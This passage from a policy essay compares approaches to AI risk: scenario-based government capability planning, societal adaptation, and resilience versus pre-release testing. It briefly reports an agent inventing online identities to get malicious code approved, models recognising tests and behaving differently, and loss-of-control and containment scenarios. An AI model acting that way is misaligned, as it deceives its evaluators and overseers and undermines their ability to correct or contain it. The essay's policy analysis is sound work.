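Proponents of this approach criticise governments for "predict-then-act" planning, in which they rank dangers by likelihood and impact and then prepare for those at the top. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as anything officials expect to happen less than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

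Their main example is British planning before COVID-19. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. They say the preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading the disease, which made the response ineffective. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

But the planners were right to expect a pandemic. Their mistake was to prepare for only one kind, so the example is better evidence against relying on a single scenario than against forecasting. Learning sooner about infection without symptoms would also have helped, because officials could have changed the plan.

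The proposed method has six steps:

1. **Choose the kinds of crisis.** The pilot covered hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and concentration of power.
2. **Write varied scenarios.** For hacking, planners ask whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations (2³), and planners look for a scenario to fit each one, however unlikely it seems.
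3. **List what government might have to do.** Each entry pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. The full list has 65 entries.
4. **Rate each action in each scenario.** Raters ask whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score how well it would work and how much harm it would do.
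5. **Apply a decision rule.** A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which an action would help without severe side effects. A minister who fears only the worst outcomes can count just the scenarios that threaten human existence.
6. **Repeat the exercise** when events pass markers that officials have agreed in advance.

The second step responds to an American precedent. In the 2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios that federal emergency planners used were about terrorism, which skewed their list of capabilities.

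The pilot rated only 13 of the 65 actions, each at most twice, so its results are tentative. Coordination within government and with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. But when the researchers counted only actions that would decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a deployed model qualified in 32 per cent. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 actions had no substitute, so a government that prepared only some of them might still fail.

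Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments start by deciding which body would lead in each kind of crisis and checking that body's contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. These steps would cost little and seem sensible whether or not one trusts the ratings.

Their method still involves plenty of guesswork. Planners have to guess whether a shutdown order that no government has ever issued would work, though they don't have to estimate how likely a model is to escape. The researchers concede this, and they acknowledge two other limits. If every scenario counts equally, the people who choose the scenarios effectively decide what matters, and the method can't be used to work out when a government should spend the money.

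Mengesha and colleagues are a little unfair to testing institutes when they describe pre-deployment tests as predict-then-act. Testing a finished model is closer to measuring than to predicting, and a test result can trigger a plan that officials made earlier. They also see merit in such commitments, which settle who will act without anyone having to predict when.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

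*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts responses by the stage at which they interrupt a harm. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation covers everything society can do about the last three stages, taking the available AI as given.

Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage when it does succeed. If criminals use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff to spot the emails and limiting who may open sensitive files. It can limit the damage by planting misleading documents on its servers, so that thieves can't trust what they steal.

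Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more as developers become harder to control. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

But they want adaptation to complement controls on models, not replace them. Their senior author, Markus Anderljung, was also the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed licensing for the highest-risk activities.

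### Three situations compared

Suppose officials expect AI agents to be able to break into poorly defended hospital networks on their own in twelve months. The ability might arrive on time, or after only four months. Or the harm might come from something nobody predicted, such as agents filing so many plausible benefit appeals that a tribunal can't hear the genuine ones.

| Situation | What a testing institute can do | What a response-focused body can do |
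|---|---|---|
| The hacking ability arrives in month 12, as expected | Confirm it before release, test the model's safeguards and warn which weaknesses it exploits | Have hospitals repair known flaws by then, keep backups ready and rehearse recovery |
| It arrives in month 4 | Detect it early if the developer provides access, and correct the forecast | Use whatever backups and plans already exist, and speed up the most urgent repairs |
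| Agents swamp the tribunal | Probably nothing beforehand, but afterwards reproduce the behaviour and find which models are capable of it | Collect reports, name a lead agency, limit automated filings and clear the backlog |

In the hacking cases, attackers have an opening for roughly as long as repairs take, minus the warning time. If repairs take six months and hospitals get one month's warning, the opening lasts five months. A second month of warning would reduce it to four, while halving the repair time would reduce it to two. Even with no warning, halving the repair time would cut the opening from six months to three. These figures are illustrative, and speeding up repairs in every hospital would probably cost far more than running a testing institute.

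The response-focused body's clearest advantage is in handling unlisted harms, but only if it has a general duty to receive reports and the authority to bring in other agencies. Testers sometimes find unlisted harms too. While testing hacking ability, Britain's institute saw an agent invent online identities to get malicious code approved.

### Early information and harms without recovery

Supporters of testing institutes can reply that resilience also depends on early information, and advocates of resilience largely agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes early warning systems, and Bernardi and colleagues make identifying and forecasting risks the first step of adaptation. They also want companies to test models before release in collaboration with governments. Even measuring resilience involves some prediction. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure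 it and gives resilience to "forecasted shocks" as an example.

However, organisations can build resilience with less precise information. A hospital that knows AI is getting better at hacking has enough reason to buy backups, even if nobody can say when the next jump will come. Advance knowledge is most useful for choosing among expensive specialised defences.

Advocates of resilience have a harder time answering the objection that some harms may leave no chance to recover. A permanent loss of control over AI could not be remedied, so protection against it would depend entirely on avoidance and defence.

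Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a biological weapon. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, which helps wherever the attacker got the knowledge. This is a good argument if the screening is working before a dangerous model spreads.

They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further observations resolved the uncertainty. They also expect organisations to reject a system that misreads simple instructions long before trusting it with anything important. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in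 Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that existential threats are valid concerns and that he is glad people research them.

The AI Futures Project objects to calling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority. The asteroid comparison supports that objection, because astronomers settled the matter by observing closely while there was still time to act. If research can show whether a grave risk is real, a government has a strong reason to fund it. We can also rely less on early failures to expose a bad system now that some models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They may be right, but somebody has to solve it before companies give such systems important work.

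In the capability-planning pilot, containment, such as cutting off computing power or a deployed model, was the only kind of action found necessary in existential scenarios but not in lesser catastrophes. To prepare to respond to the worst cases, a government would therefore need the power to shut AI systems down, which is close to the powers that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

### Shared measures and the dispute over restriction

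Supporters of testing institutes and advocates of resilience recommend many of the same measures. Both want developers to disclose more and report incidents, and both want the law to protect whistleblowers. They also want governments to hire technical experts, fund research on risks and help defenders use AI. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues also invited government evaluators, academics and nonprofits to scrutinise companies' claims about their agents.

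Resilience depends even more than testing does on the government acting on the warnings it gets, because a legislature has to fund it and many agencies have to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this, which helps explain why restrictions a president can impose alone look attractive. They prefer to repair the normal process, although CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has been shrinking.

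The two sides mainly disagree about restricting a model before it has caused harm, though they roughly agree on how much time a restriction gains. Narayanan and Kapoor think rivals catch up within a few months, and Britain's institute gives a similar estimate for hacking by open-weight models. For hacking, both positions allow for a short delay during which defenders can use the model, and Bernardi and colleagues favour staged release for a similar reason. A delay would achieve less against biological weapons, unless somebody used it to improve screening.

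The two sides disagree more sharply about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor want many people to have capable models, partly because a flaw in a single dominant model would expose every product that relies on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s. Their opponents reply that once a model's weights are published, a government that changes its mind cannot recall them.

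Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a permanent licensing system based on predictions about superintelligence, but a much weaker one to a temporary hold on a model that testers have seen break into realistic networks, because other testers can check the result. The two sides disagree most about a model that has passed every test but might still be dangerous in a way that nobody could reverse once its weights were public.
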